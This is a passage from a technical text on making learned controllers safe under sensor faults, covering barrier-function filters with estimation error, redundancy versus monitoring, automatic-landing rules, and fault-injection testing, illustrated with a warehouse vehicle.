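With $e_0 = 0.5$ m, $\bar{v} = 0.2$ m and $\ell = 1$ per second, the bound falls from 0.5 m at the start to 0.31 m after one second and approaches 0.2 m. The filter can therefore become less cautious as readings come in. The errors need not average to zero, so the bound covers a constant bias below $\bar{v}$.

A bound that changes with time also handles missing readings well. Suppose the range sensor stops reporting 3 m from the wall, when the bound is 0.2 m. The vehicle then estimates its distance from its wheel count, and the bound grows by 0.1 m per second. Ignoring speed error, the filter brakes after 0.86 seconds, at an estimated 1.29 m from the wall. The filter needs no separate rule for the dropout because the growing uncertainty eventually makes it stop the vehicle.

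This method requires the filter to always have a permitted command that satisfies the tightened constraint. Having one for the original constraint does not guarantee this. The method must also account for jumps in the estimate when a new reading corrects it. If the estimate drops from 1.35 m to 1.25 m in one cycle, the vehicle is already past the braking point of 1.32 m without having had a chance to brake there.

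### Running several estimators side by side

A single error bound wide enough for a badly broken sensor would make the safety filter stop the vehicle almost everywhere. If there are several sensors, the filter can instead estimate the state under different assumptions about which ones are wrong. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of fault patterns, each a set of sensors that may be wrong together. For every pattern, a Kalman filter estimates the state without those sensors, and each estimate gives its own set of safe commands. A command that belongs to all the sets is safe whichever pattern has occurred.

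When the vehicle approaches a wall, braking is always a command that satisfies every estimate. Steering between two rows of shelves is harder. Suppose the vehicle is 0.6 m to the right of the centre line, sensor A is faulty, and the list contains the patterns "A is wrong" and "B is wrong". A third sensor, C, is always available.

| Estimate | Sensors used | Position relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
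| 1 | B and C | 0.60 m to the right |
| 2 | A and C | 0.50 m to the left |
| Referee | C only | 0.55 m to the right |

The first estimate may require steering left and the second steering right, so no command satisfies both. The method then checks whether the estimates differ by more than a threshold, say 0.4 m. These do, so it compares each with the referee, which uses neither suspect sensor, and discards any that is at least half the threshold away. Estimate 2 is 1.05 m away, so the method discards it. If the remaining estimates still conflict, the method removes the patterns whose estimates fit their own sensor readings worst, until one command satisfies all those left.

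With $m$ fault patterns, this takes $m$ estimators plus one for each pair of patterns to resolve disagreements, or $m(m+1)/2$ in total. Two patterns need three estimators, and ten need 55. The state must also remain detectable after removing the sensors affected by any two patterns. If several sensors measure the same quantity directly and any one may fail, at least three are needed, the same number as for majority voting.

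The system stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ (here $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk, not the earlier margin) if four conditions hold. The fault must be on the list, the estimate that excludes the faulty sensors must stay within its error bound, the thresholds must rarely discard that estimate, and the filter must find a suitable command whenever the remaining estimates agree closely enough.

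Zhang and colleagues use a trained neural network for $h$, because a suitable function is hard to write by hand for complicated systems. They train it to cover as much of the safe region as possible and penalise it wherever it includes an unsafe state or leaves no safe command. The safety filter then contains a learned component, so its guarantee depends on how well the training covered the possible states.

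They tested the method in two simulations:

- A mobile robot had to stay on a road and at least 0.2 units from a pedestrian while one of its position readings was false. With an ordinary neural barrier function it hit the pedestrian, and with the fault-tolerant one it passed safely.
- A spacecraft had to stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a satellite. It kept a proper distance with the fault-tolerant function but not with the ordinary one.

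These results show that ignoring sensor faults can make a barrier function fail, but single trajectories give little evidence of how often the new method would fail. The formal guarantee also assumes that the spacing between training points shrinks towards zero. For the spacecraft, the spacing was 1 unit in each of six dimensions, which is four times the minimum distance to the satellite. Training reduced the penalties to about zero at the sampled points, but this does not prove that the function is valid between them.

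The method can also fail when a fault is missing from its list of patterns. The robot measured each of its two position coordinates twice, and the list allowed only the second reading of each to be wrong. If the first reading of one coordinate failed instead, every estimator would use it. The estimate that also used the correct second reading would be less wrong than the other, but the method could discard it in a conflict because it would differ more from the referee, which would rely on the bad reading alone.

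### Designing the estimator and the filter together

Engineers often design the estimator first, work out its error, and then add a margin for that error to the filter. Two methods from 2026 instead design the estimator and filter together.

Van Wijk and colleagues build on the idea of simulating a backup manoeuvre. At every step, their filter:

1. starts from the current estimate and simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over for the next $T$ seconds;
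2. surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path;
3. checks that the whole tube stays in the safe region and ends in a small set where the backup can keep the system despite the estimation error;
4. chooses the command closest to the main controller's that preserves this property, with an allowance for the corrections that new readings make to the estimate.

If no command passes the last step, the backup controller takes over. It has been proven able to keep the true state safe within the actuators' limits, which a simple tightened constraint does not guarantee.

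The tube widens the further ahead the filter simulates. For a general system, van Wijk and colleagues bound its radius by a formula that grows exponentially with time, and they warn that this bound may be impractical for systems whose behaviour changes quickly with the state. The bound for a linear system is much tighter. In their first simulated test, which resembles the warehouse vehicle, a cart has to stay between −2 and 2 units using only noisy position readings. The initial error bound of 0.2 grows by a factor of 2.4 over the filter's two-second simulation, so at the start the filter has to allow for an error of 0.48 at the end of the path. As readings arrive, the error bound shrinks and the filter restricts the cart less.

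The cart stayed within its limits, although the simulation left out a term in the theory that accounts for changes in the margin. In the second simulation, a deliberately unsafe controller commanded a spacecraft to spin too fast. A standard backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state let the spacecraft exceed the limit, but the new filter did not. For the spacecraft, van Wijk and colleagues assumed a decaying bound on the estimation error instead of deriving one. The theory also assumes the model of the motion is exact and the measurement noise stays within a known limit, so neither simulation shows what happens when a failed sensor's error exceeds that limit.

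*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) reduces how much has to be estimated. A filter for a linear system needs only certain weighted sums of the state's components, not the full state. The filter's settings determine which sums it needs, and a functional observer estimates them directly.

Their example limits an aircraft's sideslip, the angle at which air meets it from the side, to 0.25 degrees. Moving the ailerons affects the second derivative of the sideslip first, so the filter requires

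$$\ddot{h} + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot{h} + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \geq 0$$

where $h$ is the distance from the limit and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are positive gains. Mousavi and colleagues deliberately chose sensors that cannot observe one component of the aircraft's motion, which dies out by itself at a rate of about 1.39 per second. With gains of 2 and 4, the filter needs a sum that includes this hidden component, and no observer of this kind can make its error shrink faster than the component itself decays. With gains of 1.39 and 4, the hidden component cancels, and the computer can calculate the sum directly from the sensor readings.

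The order of the gains also affects the set of states from which the guarantee holds, even though swapping them leaves the inequality unchanged. At zero sideslip, putting 4 first allows the angle to change by up to 1 degree per second, compared with 0.35 degrees per second if 1.39 comes first.

The filter needs a margin only against overestimating the sum, because underestimating it makes the filter more cautious. With gains of 2 and 4, the margin shrinks at the same rate as the hidden component and falls to 1% of its initial value after about 3.3 seconds. In simulation, the unfiltered command produced a sideslip of about 1.45 degrees, while both versions of the filter kept it within 0.25 degrees.

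These margins cover only an initial error in the estimate, because the model has no sensor noise or bias. With the second set of gains, the estimate has no initial error and the margin is zero. But the calculation multiplies one of the two sensor outputs by 4.85, so a bias in that output would cause an error nearly five times as large in the sum, and this error would not decay. To use the method with real sensors, a designer would have to add a permanent margin for such errors.

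### When the error bound is false

If the true estimation error exceeds the bound, the safety proof no longer applies to the true state. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) warn in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* that this compromises any safety filter that relies on the bound. A bound calculated for ordinary noise may not cover deliberately falsified readings.

If the distance error exceeds the margin by $e$ metres, the warehouse vehicle hits the wall at $\sqrt{2ae} = 2\sqrt{e}$ m/s. Even a 1 cm excess causes an impact at 0.2 m/s, and a 25 cm excess causes one at 1 m/s. The filter raises no alarm in either case, because the estimated state satisfies its constraint.

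The filter's error bound therefore has to be at least as large as the smallest error the monitor can detect. If the filter allows for errors up to 0.1 m but the monitor only reacts to errors of 0.2 m or more, an error between the two can break the guarantee without triggering an alarm. The designer can widen the filter's margin, or use a more sensitive monitor, such as the cumulative-sum test, and accept any additional false alarms.

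When the monitor shows that the bound no longer holds, the alarm has to start the braking routine rather than switch the filter off. When a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS can switch itself off because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. If the warehouse vehicle's filter did the same, the learned controller would keep driving unchecked, probably using the same wrong distance.

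## Choosing between the two designs and combining them

Each alarm on the warehouse vehicle starts the braking routine, which interrupts the work and carries some risk. Extra sensors can prevent many of these stops, but they cost money, need repairs and can all be wrong at the same time. A designer can use four questions to choose between redundancy and detection, or to decide how to combine them.

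### Four questions

1. How dangerous is a withdrawal? Let $q$ be the share of withdrawals that do harm. It usually depends on where the system is. For the warehouse vehicle, it might be one in 1,000 in an empty aisle but one in five in the middle of a lane that forklifts use.
2. Which faults are likely? A dropout is visible in a single channel, a bias shows up only in a comparison, and a glass wall can mislead every camera in the same way.
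3. Are independent channels available? *AC 120-28D* calls a function redundant only if there is more than one independent means of performing it, and adds that these means need not be identical. Three cameras behind one dirty window do not qualify.
4. How quickly can someone repair a failed channel? Until the repair, a vehicle with three sensors has only two working ones and can no longer outvote a fault.

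The answers to the first and third questions usually settle the basic design:

| | Independent channels available | No independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is safe | One monitored sensor or two compared ones, whichever costs less for the same risk | One sensor, with a monitor that uses a different kind of reference |
| Withdrawal is dangerous | At least three channels with voting, and withdrawal once too few are left | Neither design is enough, so the task has to change |

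Changing the task can mean driving more slowly, adding places to stop, or keeping a person at the controls. The likely faults then determine what the monitor has to check, and the repair time determines how long the vehicle may keep working after losing a channel.

### The case for each design

Redundancy can work without detecting the fault. If one of three range sensors reads 0.15 m too long, the median stays within the range of the two good readings from the start. A monitor that requires three residuals above 0.2 m takes about six seconds to detect the same error. Redundancy also keeps the vehicle working, so it depends less on a good fallback. Zheng and colleagues consider it the most robust option for faults inside a vehicle.

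They also point out the cost and weight of redundancy, and warn that voting and handover logic can fail in ways that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. The hold rule on the Qantas A330 failed in this way. A more basic objection is that voting only helps when the channels disagree. It also hides the first failure, so without a monitor the vehicle can lose its spare channel without anyone knowing. These objections are good reasons to monitor redundant channels, but they don't show that a single channel would be better.

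Detection is cheaper, and it can catch faults that all the channels share. The reference can be much cruder than the sensor it checks, as long as it fails for different reasons. For example, a wrongly marked calibration gauge doesn't affect the wheel count.

Detecting a failure triggers a withdrawal rather than removing the failure, and the withdrawal is only as safe as the fallback. Many published methods assume that the system recognises a fault the instant it begins. Zheng and colleagues note that real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so the system may react late or switch back and forth between modes. In a fleet, a shared trigger can also make many vehicles withdraw at once, which may be what happened in Wuhan.

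The choice between the two designs depends largely on what share of failures affect all channels together and what share of stops do harm.

### One year of driving

Suppose the warehouse vehicle drives 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day. Each range sensor fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, and 5% of failures have a common cause that makes all the sensors wrong in the same way. Assume for now that every undetected failure does harm and that there are no false alarms. With $U$ undetected failures and $S$ stops a year, the expected number of harmful events is

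$$H = U + qS$$

A single sensor fails $0.00001 \cdot 5{,}000 = 0.05$ times a year. If its monitor catches 90% of these failures, 0.005 go undetected and 0.045 lead to a stop.

When two sensors are compared, common-cause failures go undetected because the readings still agree. These failures happen $0.05 \cdot 0.05 = 0.0025$ times a year. Each sensor also fails separately 0.0475 times a year, and every separate failure causes a disagreement, so the vehicle stops $2 \cdot 0.0475 = 0.095$ times a year.

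Three sensors with median selection have the same 0.0025 common-cause failures a year. One of the three fails on its own 0.1425 times a year, but the vehicle has to stop only if another fails before the repair. If repair takes up to 24 operating hours, the probability of a second failure in that time is about $2 \cdot 0.0000095 \cdot 24 \approx 0.0005$, which gives fewer than 0.0001 such stops a year.

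| Design | Undetected failures | Stops | Harmful events if one stop in ten does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor with a 90% monitor | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0095 |
| Two compared sensors | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| Median of three, repair within 24 hours | 0.0025 | under 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, these totals correspond to about 9.5, 12 and 2.5 harmful events a year.

It may seem odd that two sensors do worse than one. The second sensor halves the undetected failures, but it is also another part that can fail, and every separate failure of either sensor stops the vehicle. The two designs tie when

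$$0.005 + 0.045q = 0.0025 + 0.095q$$

which gives $q = 0.05$, or one harmful stop in twenty. If stops are safer than that, two compared sensors are better than one monitored sensor. The result also depends heavily on the monitor. If it caught 95% of failures, the single sensor would have the same 0.0025 undetected failures as the pair and half as many stops.

The third sensor lets the system tell which reading is wrong, so the vehicle can continue. This matters a lot when stopping is dangerous and very little when it is harmless. The third sensor does not reduce undetected failures, because two sensors already expose every separate failure by disagreeing, and a failure with a common cause goes undetected with three sensors just as it does with two.

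A third sensor can increase undetected failures. The model above assumes that a common cause always affects every sensor, but at Perpignan ice froze two of the three vanes and left the third working. IEC 61508 adjusts for such cases by multiplying the common-cause fraction by 1.5, which raises the three-sensor design's undetected failures to 0.00375 a year. Two compared sensors would then be safer if fewer than about one stop in 75 caused harm.

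With these figures, the three-sensor vehicle stops far less often than the two-sensor one even when repair is slow. If nobody repairs a failed sensor until the yearly service, the three-sensor vehicle stops about 0.006 times a year, roughly 100 times as often as with repair within a day. Delayed repair would lead to many more stops if the sensors failed ten times as often, because the number of double failures grows with the square of the failure rate.

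Combining the designs gives the lowest total. Suppose the three-sensor vehicle also has the 90% monitor, and the monitor's reference is independent enough to catch 90% of common-cause failures too. Undetected failures drop to 0.00025 a year, and another 0.00225 failures a year cause stops. If one stop in ten is harmful, the total is about 0.0005 a year, a fifth of the total with the median alone. This estimate is probably optimistic, since a monitor that catches 90% of ordinary sensor failures may catch fewer slow drifts that affect all three sensors.

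### A misreading that every channel shares

Now suppose that the range channels are cameras and that the same trained network turns their images into distances. Besides the hardware failures, the network misreads a scene dangerously at a rate of 0.000002 per hour, for instance because of a new glass partition. All the cameras then give the same wrong distance. This adds

$$0.000002 \cdot 5{,}000 = 0.01$$

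undetected failures a year to every design. The single sensor's monitor misses them too, if it relies on a map that does not yet show the partition.

| Design | Harmful events without misreadings | With misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor with a 90% monitor | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |
| Two compared sensors | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Median of three | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The network misreads a scene a fifth as often as a sensor fails, yet misreadings account for 80% of the harm in the three-sensor design. Voting cannot reduce this harm because a misreading makes all three distances wrong in the same way, so their median is wrong too.

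A monitor that does not use the network, such as an ultrasonic sensor, could catch some of the misreadings. If it catches 80% of them, 0.008 a year become stops and 0.002 remain undetected. If one stop in ten is harmful, those stops cause 0.0008 harmful events a year. The total for the three-sensor design then falls by a net 0.0072 harmful events a year, from 0.0125 to 0.0053.

False stops reduce this gain. If the monitor causes $n$ of them a year, they do $qn$ harm, and the gain disappears when

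$$n = \frac{0.008\,(1-q)}{q}$$

| Share of stops that do harm | False stops a year that cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| One in 10 | 0.072, or one in about 14 years |
| One in 100 | 0.8 |
| One in 1,000 | 8 |

These limits are strict. The learned monitors described earlier often use a threshold that allows false alarms in 5% or 10% of successful runs. At 10%, a vehicle making 100 trips a day would have about 3,650 false stops a year. The monitor would then be worthwhile only if fewer than about one stop in 450,000 caused harm.

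Such a monitor can still be useful if its alarm triggers a milder response than a stop. The vehicle could slow to 0.5 m/s and stop only if the ultrasonic sensor also reports an obstacle. At that speed, it can stop in about 20 cm, including response time. Slowing down can also cause harm, but probably much less often than sudden braking. The designer would have to estimate that risk separately, along with the effect of the lost time.

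The misreading rate is the least certain figure in this comparison. A manufacturer can estimate a range sensor's failure rate from returned units, but the misreading rate depends on the building as well as the network, so adding glass walls can change it.

### Automatic landing as a combined design

Airliners that land automatically in fog combine redundancy and detection, and their rules specify when to continue a landing and when to abandon it. The operating rules are in the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), the companion to its circular on equipment.

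The FAA counts everything needed for the landing, including sensors, hydraulics and electrical power, as part of a fail-operational landing system. One typical arrangement has three autopilots, so at least two remain for the system to compare after a failure. Another has two fail-passive autopilots, each with two channels. When the channels in one autopilot disagree, that autopilot disconnects without disturbing the aircraft, and the other completes the landing. Because each autopilot detects its own failures, the system can switch to the other without a vote to identify the faulty one.

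EASA also requires designers to take special precautions against common causes that would make redundant subsystems disconnect, or warn of a failure, at the same time. Without these precautions, two autopilots with the same oversensitive monitor could both disconnect in one gust, even though neither had failed.

The decision to continue depends on the alert height. The airline chooses this height above the runway, subject to FAA approval. It can be at most 200 feet and is typically at least 50 feet.

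- If a redundant part of the aircraft's landing system fails above the alert height, the crew must break off the approach and climb away. The same applies to a failure in the relevant ground equipment.
- If a single failure occurs below the alert height, the system can complete the landing with what remains. From then on it has to act as a fail-passive system.

Above the alert height, a missed approach mainly causes delay and burns extra fuel, and the crew can try again or fly to another airport. Close to the ground it is riskier, because the aircraft may touch the runway before it starts to climb. The danger of withdrawing, $q$, therefore rises as the aircraft descends, while the time in which a second failure could occur gets shorter. The alert height turns this trade-off into a rule the crew can apply without calculation.

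The equipment follows the same rule. According to the FAA's airworthiness circular, the system must alert the crew if it loses fail-operational capability above the alert height. Below that height it must suppress this alert, presumably because the crew no longer needs to act on it and could be distracted. Alerts for a total loss remain active.

The short exposure also keeps the required reliability achievable. For a fail-operational system, the FAA counts the time from 200 feet to touchdown, which is around 17 seconds at a typical descent rate of about 12 feet per second. A channel with the warehouse sensor's failure rate would have a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of failing in that time. But if the same channel can fail unnoticed and someone tests it only every ten flight hours, the probability that it has already failed averages $5 \times 10^{-5}$, about a thousand times higher.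 The FAA therefore requires applicants to deal with hidden faults that exist before the 17 seconds begin. Where the calculation relies on checks by crews or technicians, EASA wants the check intervals in the aircraft's manuals.

An aircraft with a fail-passive system is more restricted. The crew uses a decision height, usually at least 50 feet, by which the pilot must see enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. If the system fails at any point before touchdown, the FAA requires a missed approach, although the pilot may continue if that seems safer.

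The difference shows in the permitted weather, which the rules express as runway visual range, a measure of how far a pilot can see along the runway. The lowest values at touchdown are:

| Landing system | System that steers along the runway afterwards | Lowest visual range |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive | Any approved type, or none | 600 ft (175 m) |
| Fail-operational | None | 600 ft (175 m) |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 ft (125 m) |
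| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 ft (75 m) |

The second row shows that redundancy in one function does not help if the next function has none. An aircraft that can land itself after a failure but cannot steer itself along the runway still needs a pilot who can see the runway.

If one part of a fail-operational system is out of order before an approach, the crew may use the system as a fail-passive one, with the higher visibility limit. They are not allowed to make that switch during the approach. The FAA wants them to fly a missed approach instead, so that they never have to work out new limits while descending through the last few hundred feet.

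### What carries over to a learned controller

The alert height works for any task with a stretch where stopping is dangerous. Suppose the warehouse vehicle must cross a forklift lane 5 m wide. With the response time from the earlier budget, it needs 1.54 m to stop, so the designer draws a line 1.54 m before the lane. The vehicle may cross the line only if all three range sensors are working. If one fails before the line, the vehicle stops and waits or takes another route. Once past the line, the vehicle continues to the other side even if a sensor fails.

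A metre-long vehicle at 2 m/s clears the lane 3.8 seconds after crossing the line. The probability that one of the two remaining sensors fails in that time is about one in 50 million, whereas stopping in the lane might do harm one time in five. The software should therefore not brake in the lane just because redundancy is lost. It should still respond to obstacles, and it needs a rule for when the remaining sensors disagree, such as continuing on the wheel count until the vehicle has left the lane.

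Other landing rules also apply directly to vehicles. A vehicle can check its sensors for hidden faults shortly before a dangerous stretch, and its speed limit can depend on how many channels are working, as an aircraft's visibility limit does. It can also be barred from switching to a lower class halfway through. None of these rules depends on how the controller works, so a learned controller can have the same protection as an ordinary one.

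The fail-passive part is harder to transfer because it relies on a trained pilot. The pilot looks at the runway, which provides a check independent of the landing system's sensors. The pilot also flies the missed approach by hand if necessary, and decides whether continuing would be safer. The FAA's criteria for recurrent pilot training include an approach in the lowest permitted visibility that ends in a climb from below the alert or decision height. According to EASA, showing that a go-around is safe typically takes about ten of them in flight tests.

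Zheng and colleagues describe vehicles at Level 4 and above, on the usual scale of driving automation, as operating without a human fallback. A remote operator is usually too slow for a withdrawal that has to work within seconds. So the fallback must be automatic, and the designer has to recalculate how often it may be needed.

EASA allows a fail-passive landing system to be lost once in a thousand approaches, which is acceptable because pilots nearly always recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots fail to recover once in 1,000 losses, while a car's automatic fallback fails once in 20. To be equally safe, the car's main system could hand over to the fallback only once in 50,000 trips, which is 50 times less often. Improving the fallback is likely to be easier. Zheng and colleagues cite one candidate, a "Blind Safe Stop" that Jonasson and colleagues validated for a car that has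 lost all external positioning. It uses only the wheel speeds and the steering angle, so it does not need the sensors whose loss would trigger it. It also cannot detect pedestrians, which limits how far a car should travel this way.

Sensors can share a misreading in aviation too. Some aircraft land using satellite positioning corrected by a ground station, and rare disturbances in the upper atmosphere can make the position wrong without the system or the crew noticing. More receivers on board would not remove an error that is already in the signal. The FAA requires applicants to simulate the landing with the worst error that the monitoring could miss, and to show that the aircraft can handle it.

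That approach works because engineers can put a limit on the undetected error. They usually can't do so for a trained network in an open environment. According to Zheng and colleagues, strict safety guarantees are typically lost when perception errors may be unbounded. The glass partition made the warehouse vehicle's reported distance 2 m too long, and shelves further away would have made the error larger. A designer can set a limit by using a physically different sensor to cap the distance that the network reports, but the limit holds only for obstacles that this sensor can detect.

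## Testing the design and meeting the standards

The comparison of designs used assumed figures, such as a monitor that catches 90% of faults and a response time of 0.27 seconds. An assessor has to check these figures on the finished vehicle. Waiting for real faults would take too long, because a range sensor that fails 0.05 times a year would take about 6,000 years to fail 299 times. Assessors therefore cause the faults themselves, a method called fault injection.

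### Listing the faults

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into five groups by origin. The table adds an example from the warehouse to each group and lists the automotive standard that covers it.

| Origin | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The sensor's laser weakens with age | ISO 26262 |
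| Calibration | A knock tilts the sensor towards the floor | ISO 26262 |
| Software | An update attaches wrong time stamps | ISO 26262 |
| Environment | Dust swallows part of the echo | ISO 21448 |
| Several causes together | A weak laser and some dust hide a shelf that neither would hide alone | Often both |

ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken. The glass partition case falls under ISO 21448, so an assessor who lists only malfunctions will miss it.

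Possenti and colleagues also published a toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Each routine has four levels of severity, and the toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault it contains. The routines imitate the symptoms of faults, not their physical causes, and the published examples alter recorded drives. Altered recordings can show whether a monitor raises an alarm, but not whether the fallback then works.

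### Where to inject

The assessor can cause failures at the sensor itself by smearing mud on the lens, pulling out a cable or standing a sheet of glass in the aisle. This tests everything from the optics to the brakes, but it is slow and hard to repeat exactly.

Testers can inject faults into the data path by using software to replace sensor readings before they reach the controller. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this between the perception software and the control software of simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 crossings without faults and 9,661 with one of six kinds of false perception. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delay and a drift in the measured angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A drift in position did not significantly raise the odds,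 but it significantly reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle, so a test that counted only collisions would miss its effect.

Injecting a fault into the state estimate bypasses the sensors and the perception software, including any checks they contain. If the assessor writes a frozen distance straight into the warehouse vehicle's state estimate, the monitor that compares raw readings with the wheel count still receives correct readings. The test then records a miss that a real frozen sensor would not have caused. The injection point must therefore be upstream of every monitor under test.

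The assessor can also alter the images that enter a trained network, for instance by replacing them with black or outdated pictures.

Simulation makes thousands of such runs practical, but a simulated computer may respond faster than the real one. *FaultGene* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the driving software's embedded computer to a simulated road. One of the systems tested is PilotNet, a network that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands.

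### Black and frozen cameras

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) injected camera faults into two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T. Each model controlled a simulated robot arm using one camera on the scene and one on the wrist. The fault either turned one camera's image black or froze it at the moment the fault began. The physical measurements used 150 runs per condition, covering ten tasks from 15 starting positions each.

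The results for π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start of the run were:

| Share of runs in which the arm | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed its task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Recorded over 100 N of contact force for at least a quarter of a second | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

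Both faults ruin the task, but the frozen image is far more dangerous because the arm kept acting on a scene that no longer existed. The arm tended to move less when the image was black.

The results depended considerably on when the fault was injected. When the wrist image froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 69.3% of its tasks, and only 6.7% of runs broke a speed limit. However, a fault at that stage could make the arm drop the object it was holding. After a wrist-image blackout, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs, while a version trained without readings of the arm's own position dropped it in 28.7%.

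A frozen image also took time to affect the commands. For the first second, they were almost the same as in a run without a fault, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds they bore almost no relation to that run's commands. A test that ended after one second would have missed this. A monitor that checks only commands would have had little to detect in that second, whereas a simple check for identical images could raise an alarm within a few frames, leaving time for a fallback.

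Suh and colleagues tested the controllers without a monitor or a fallback, so their figures show what happens when a fault is missed, not how often a safety layer would miss one. They also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 put a block in a bowl nine times when the scene camera was black and five times when it was frozen, but never when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have. With so few trials, nine successes are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, and five with 24% to 76%.

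An assessor should record more than task success, as one of the attempted remedies shows. Suh and colleagues replaced the network's internal representation of the faulty image with an average taken from normal images. With the scene camera black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of runs in which the arm disturbed other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%.

### Timing, operating state and what to record

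For the warehouse vehicle, the assessor could combine the seven faults from the first table of sensor failures with three severities, four speeds, five distances from the wall and two floor surfaces, for a total of 840 combinations. The distances should include the worst case, a fault just before the filter would step in at 1.54 m. Each fault should start at a random moment within the 20-millisecond cycle, because a fault that always starts right after a reading may never expose a timing problem in the software.

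Each run should record:

- whether an alarm came and how long after the fault began, or for drift, how large the error had become;
- how long the switch to the fallback and the build-up of brake force took;
- whether the fallback finished its manoeuvre without the failed sensor;
- the closest distance to the wall, any impact speed and the hardest braking.

The assessor also has to define a miss before testing starts. An alarm that comes too late for the vehicle to stop should count as a miss, even though the log will show a detection. Fault-free twin runs, which Mittag and colleagues used, are useful because a learned controller may brake hard at a certain corner even without a fault.

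### Several channels, recovery and whole fleets

Tests of single faults can't show what happens when two channels fail together. With three range sensors and seven kinds of fault, there are $3 \cdot 7^2 = 147$ ways for two sensors to fail. The most important are those in which both give the same wrong value, as the frozen vanes did at Perpignan. The assessor should also vary the interval between two faults. Spacing spikes at random intervals between 0.02 and 2 seconds would have had a fair chance of finding the gap at the end of the Qantas A330's 1.2-second hold.

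Recovery should be tested separately. The warehouse vehicle returns control to the learned controller after 50 good readings, so the assessor can clear a fault for 49 readings, reintroduce it, and check that the learned controller stays disconnected. The assessor can also clear a fault just as the fallback begins to brake. Whenever the learned controller is reconnected, the motor command should change smoothly.

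A fleet test disables something that all the vehicles share, such as a map server. Suppose 40 warehouse vehicles stop when the server fails, and two employees work separately, each taking two minutes to check and restart a vehicle. The last vehicle moves again after 40 minutes, even if every vehicle has behaved as designed. The assessor should record where the vehicles stopped, which routes they blocked and how long the queue for help became. Statistically, the test is one trial, not 40, because a single event stopped all the vehicles. The assessor can repeat it in simulation with the vehicles in different places, and check the simulated restart times with a smaller live test.

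### How many injections

Suppose a safety layer misses faults with probability $p$. The probability that it passes $n$ independent injections without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, an assessor needs enough injections to bring this down to 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Miss rate to rule out | Injections with no miss | Injections with one miss |
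|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Supporting the 90% detection rate assumed for the monitor in the comparison of designs would take only 29 fault injections without a miss. Supporting a claim of 99.99% would take about 30,000, which is feasible only in simulation for most machines.

These figures apply to the whole mix of faults in the test. If the assessor divides 299 injections equally among seven kinds of fault, each kind gets about 43, and passing all of them rules out only a miss rate above about 7% for that kind. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% for each kind takes 299 injections per kind, or 2,093 in total.

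Developers must also set the number of injections in advance. A design that misses exactly 1% of faults passes a test of 299 injections one time in twenty. If the developer may repeat the test up to ten times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40%. When engineers repair the cause of a miss, they must restart the count, because the earlier runs were on the old design.

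Fault-injection tests do not measure how often false alarms occur. To show that the ultrasonic monitor stays below the earlier limit of one false stop in about 14 years, the assessor needs about 42 vehicle-years of driving with working sensors and no false stops, which 100 vehicles would accumulate in five months.

### Repeated runs and unfamiliar faults

The formula assumes that each injection is sampled independently from the situations the vehicle will meet. If an assessor freezes the sensor 299 times at 3 m from the same wall at 2 m/s, the runs differ only in noise, and in a simulator without randomness they are identical. The vehicle could pass all of them and still fail whenever the floor is wet.

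Most real test plans lie somewhere in between. A common correction for runs that come in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same group. In the study by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 never exceeded a joint speed limit in 150 runs with a black wrist camera. If those runs were independent, this would rule out a rate above 2%. But they came from ten tasks with 15 runs each. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 within a task, they are worth about 39 independent runs and rule out only rates above about 7%. There was also just one trained network per condition. As Suh and colleagues acknowledge, their statistics do not capture how a second training run might differ, so a retrained controller needs new tests wherever the outcome depends on its behaviour.

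Varying the test conditions more raises the effective number of tests. To estimate the miss rate in service, the assessor should draw speeds, places and fault times at random, in the proportions expected in service use. Random draws rarely include the worst moment for a fault, so the plan also needs deliberate worst-case tests, which the assessor should report separately.

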